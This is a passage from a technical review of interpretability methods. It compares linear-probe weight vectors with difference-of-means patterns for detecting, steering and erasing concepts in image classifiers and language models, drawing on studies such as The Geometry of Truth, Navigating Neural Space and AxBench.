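Suppressors are also only one cause of misleading maps. In the watermark study, Clark and colleagues suggest that a network may reduce a watermark's effect by subtracting some of the pixels it covers from others, and PatternLocal might correct for that. But they also found that methods highlight a watermark simply because it stands out, and PatternLocal's use of the covariance could increase this highlighting. Suppose a watermark covers 100 pixels that brighten together, and the surrogate gives each a weight of only 0.01. After the correction, each scores as high as an independent pixel with the same variance and a weight of 1.

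## Patterns and weights for directions inside a network

The methods so far score a network's inputs, but researchers also often use linear models to study what a network represents between input and output. They record the activations of one layer (the outputs of its neurons) for many examples that contain a concept and many that don't. The concept might be a sticking plaster in photographs of skin, or the truth of a sentence. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart, and often treat its weight vector as the direction in which the network represents the concept. Although the network is non-linear, the probe is a linear model with correlated inputs, so its weights can mislead in the same way as those of a brain-scan classifier.

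People use such a direction to detect the concept in new examples and to explain what the later layers do with the concept. They also use it for steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network runs, to change its output. A direction that is good for one of these purposes may be poor for another.

### Two directions from the same activations

Let $h$ be the vector of activations, and let the label $t$ be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. The two groups have average activations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, and $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the difference of means. If $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each group, the linear discriminant analysis described earlier has the weights

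$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds this direction too, if both groups are Gaussian with this covariance and the data are unlimited. The covariance of the activations with the label is much simpler. With $\pi$ the share of examples that contain the concept,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,t) = \pi\mu_1 - \pi\big(\pi\mu_1 + (1-\pi)\mu_0\big) = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu.$$

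So for two groups, the pattern is the difference of means, up to scale. The covariance formula from neuroimaging leads to the same place from the weights, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The covariance over all examples is $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$, and therefore

$$\Sigma_h w = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu.$$

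Suppose a concept raises one neuron's average activation by 1 and leaves a second neuron's unchanged. Both neurons also respond to something else, such as sentence length, so their activations are correlated. Among inputs with the concept, and among inputs without it, each neuron's activation has variance 1 and the correlation is 0.9. The difference of means is $(1,0)$, and the probe's weights are proportional to $(1,-0.9)$, 42 degrees away. The weights make a much better detector, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.76 for the difference of means. But to imitate the concept's effect on the activations, one would add the difference of means, which raises only the first neuron.

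Erasing a concept also requires removing the difference of means, $\Delta\mu$. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that removing a single direction can destroy all linearly readable information about a two-valued concept only if that direction is $\Delta\mu$. In the example, a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.63 after the weight vector's direction is removed.

The difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the groups. In Marks and Tegmark's sentences about which country a city is in, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the language model assigns to the sentence. In the negated versions ("is not in"), the correlation is −0.63. A direction computed from the first set alone may therefore depend heavily on probability. Training on both sets should reduce this dependence, and it did make the probes more accurate on other data.

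### Concept vectors in image classifiers

Image researchers call these directions concept activation vectors (CAVs) and usually take them from the weights of a support vector machine. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, instead regress each neuron's activation on the concept label, which gives a pattern-based CAV:

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)} = \Delta\mu.$$

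Unlike PatternNet, this method needs only one pattern for a whole layer, and a person supplies the labels.

The two kinds of CAV also react differently to scale. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the pattern by 1,000 and divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000. Both changes make sense, since the concept now changes that neuron's activation much more and a detector needs to weight it much less. But the weight vector becomes an even worse guide to how the activations change. Pahde and colleagues say that researchers often neglect to normalise activations before computing CAVs.

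They tested pattern-based concept activation vectors (CAVs) and CAVs from classifier weights on data with known concepts. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. For each image, the true concept direction is the change in activations when the concept is added. The pattern-based CAVs had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the SVM weights did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three data sets. The SVM weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activations brought the classifiers' weights closer to the true direction, but the pattern-based CAVs were still closer.

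This result is partly due to the standard used. The average change when a concept is added is itself a difference of means, so the standard favours the pattern, as it did in the 64-pixel benchmark. A fairer test is to use the direction in ways that depend on the rest of the network.

One such use is TCAV, the technique for which CAVs were invented. It takes the examples that contain a concept and counts how often a small step along the CAV would raise the class score. If $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, this is the share of examples with

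$$\nabla\tilde f(h)\cdot h^{\text{CAV}} > 0.$$

A share of 0.5 suggests no consistent influence. A network that classifies the artificial birds has to use the defining parts, so the shares for those parts should be far from 0.5. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based CAVs gave the largest possible distance from 0.5, but the CAVs based on the classifiers' weights did not. For ResNet-18, every kind of CAV reached that distance. However, the distance is the same above and below 0.5, so a CAV that wrongly showed each defining part lowering its own class's score would also reach the maximum.

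The other use is to make a network unlearn a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues trained each network further with an extra penalty on $(\nabla\tilde f(h)\cdot h^{\text{CAV}})^2$, which discourages it from responding to the artefact. They then measured accuracy on test images that all contained the artefact. The table gives these accuracies in per cent, with those on clean images in brackets. The middle column shows the results for whichever of four linear classifiers did best on the images with the artefact.

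| Network and artefact | Before correction | Best classifier weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, timestamp | 28 (82) | 37 (82) | 69 (80) |
| VGG-16, brightness | 50 (78) | 70 (69) | 75 (78) |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54 (84) | 60 (83) | 73 (76) |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48 (76) | 74 (73) | 67 (75) |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55 (87) | 55 (87) | 61 (86) |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46 (79) | 50 (79) | 61 (74) |

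The standard errors are about one percentage point. The pattern did best in five of the six cases, sometimes by a wide margin, but twice it lowered accuracy on clean images by five points or more. For real sticking plasters in the skin photographs, the choice hardly mattered. Accuracy on pictures with plasters rose from 75% to 79% for VGG-16 with the pattern, and to 78% with the best classifiers. It stayed at 79% for ResNet-18 and fell from 82% to 79% for EfficientNet-B0 with the pattern. Those two networks had relied little on the plasters to begin with.

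Pahde and colleagues recommend patterns for some purposes, but they consider a classifier's weights the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

### Truth directions in language models

Marks and Tegmark made the same comparison in language models, using the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They first looked for the activations that affect whether the model classifies a statement as true or false. They ran the model on a true statement ("The city of Toronto is in Canada"), copied the activations at one word and layer into a run on a false one ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"), and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". The activations at the end of the statement had a strong effect, as did those at the city's name and the end of the prompt.

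They then steered the model at that position. The prompt contained labelled statements about the meanings of Spanish words, followed by a new one. They took truth directions from other kinds of text, added them to the activations for false statements or subtracted them from the activations for true ones, and measured how far the model's answers moved. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as genuinely true ones, or the reverse. Each cell gives the effect of making false statements look true, then the effect of making true statements look false.

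| Source of the direction | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13; 0.19 | 0.77; 0.90 | 0.55; 0.99 | 0.58; 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33; 0.52 | 0.85; 0.97 | 0.61; 1.00 | 0.81; 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28; 0.27 | 0.71; 0.79 | 0.61; 0.96 | 0.67; 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07; 0.13 | 0.26; 0.53 | 0.54; 1.02 | 0.66; 1.03 |
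| Probable and improbable text | 0.05; 0.08 | 0.70; 0.54 | 0.18; 0.46 | 0.68; 0.27 |

Difference-of-means and logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the difference of means was far better for steering. In the larger model the gap was much narrower, and logistic regression was sometimes better.

Part of the gap probably comes from how hard each direction pushed. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For a weight vector $w$, the push is then

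$$\theta = \frac{w^\top\Delta\mu}{w^\top w}\,w,$$

which is shorter than the difference of means by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between them. In the two-neuron example, the push is $(0.55, -0.50)$, so it raises the first neuron only about half as far as the concept does. A fair comparison has to give both directions a similar chance to affect the model.

The last row of the table shows that steering along a direction can change whether a model labels a statement true, even if the direction doesn't represent truth. The directions in this row come from text that has nothing to do with facts and ends in either a probable or an improbable word. As truth detectors, they did worse than chance on some data sets. The difference of means still steered the smaller model well, perhaps because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

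### Larger comparisons of detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on 500 concepts in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. To score steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings. Each method could use its best steering strength.

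| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods were statistically indistinguishable at detecting a concept but differed greatly at steering the model towards it. Even the difference of means steered poorly compared with asking the model to include the concept.

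*AxBench* also tested sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Choosing the autoencoder direction that best detected each concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated these autoencoders. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling the directions, they got steering results close to those of fine-tuning. So a low score may reflect how researchers chose a direction rather than a limit of the method that produced it.

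Sadeghi and Becker looked at what lies between the probe and the difference of means. They used a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

in which a small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for correlations and a very large one leaves the difference of means. The ridge penalty had the same effect on the weights in the two-channel example. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. To keep a direction from winning just by disturbing the model more, they compared all directions at a strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

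Detection worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance of the activations within each group, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with a $\lambda$ at least ten times as large. In a check of ten layers per model, steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means in 59 of 60 cases.

How well a probe steers compared with the difference of means depends on the concept. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe had 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better. But the probe was trained on longer excerpts of the reviews than the steering prompts contained. When both used the same text, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models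 and shrank in the third. For truthfulness, matching the texts reduced the effect of the difference of means in Gemma by two thirds, and a direction near the best probe then steered 1.3 times as well.

The two large studies disagree about detection. The difference of means matched the probe in *AxBench* but fell well short of it in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. How they read the activations may have contributed, as *AxBench* combined scores from all the words of a passage, while Sadeghi and Becker read only the last one. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) falls in between. It found that logistic regression and SVMs were the most accurate at detecting truth, and that the difference of means was reasonably accurate.

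### What the later layers do with a direction

The weight and pattern directions depend only on the labels and on the activations at one layer, so replacing all the later layers would leave both unchanged. A probe can detect a concept perfectly even if the later layers do not use it.

In a toy model from Pahde and colleagues, the later part of the network computes $h_1 - h_2$, and the concept moves the activations along $(1,1)$. The pattern matches this direction exactly, and adding it to the activations doesn't change the output because the two effects cancel. Adding a slightly wrong direction, such as $(1, 0.5)$, does change the output, which would wrongly suggest that the network relies on the concept. The test therefore needs an accurate direction, but $\nabla\tilde f$, the gradient of the later layers, determines whether the network relies on the concept.

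In a deep network, that gradient varies with the input, and it can be zero even where a larger change would alter the output, as in the earlier examples of saturation. TCAV would then detect no influence, because it measures only the effect of small changes. Steering measures the effect of a larger change but doesn't show which later neurons produced that effect.

Experiments on language models show that the later layers respond to more than one direction. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the effect of each $w_\lambda$ by assuming that only its component along the difference of means matters. The predictions matched the shape of the measured curves well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but some values were far off. For truthfulness in Gemma, they predicted that a direction near the best probe would have 33% of the effect of the difference of means, but it had 64%, so other components of the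 push evidently affected the answer too.

A probe's score also doesn't determine what the model will produce. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), activations with the same score on a linear probe led to different probabilities of the concept in the output. With one of the two steering methods tested, steered activations typically gave the concept a lower probability than activations from ordinary text with the same probe score, so checking that method only with the probe would overestimate its effect.

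The same push can also have very different effects on different inputs. Sadeghi and Becker asked the three models factual questions and steered them towards "I don't know", using the difference of means between questions they could and couldn't answer. They divided the wrong answers into unstable ones, which a model rarely repeated when asked again, and stable ones, which it gave nearly every time. Steering turned 18 to 44% more of the unstable answers into "I don't know", but only 2 to 5% more of the stable ones. Random directions also affected the unstable answers more, though by at most 9 percentage points. Answers that are nearly tied with an alternative will flip first under almost any push, so the difference doesn't show that the later layers treat uncertainty in a special way.
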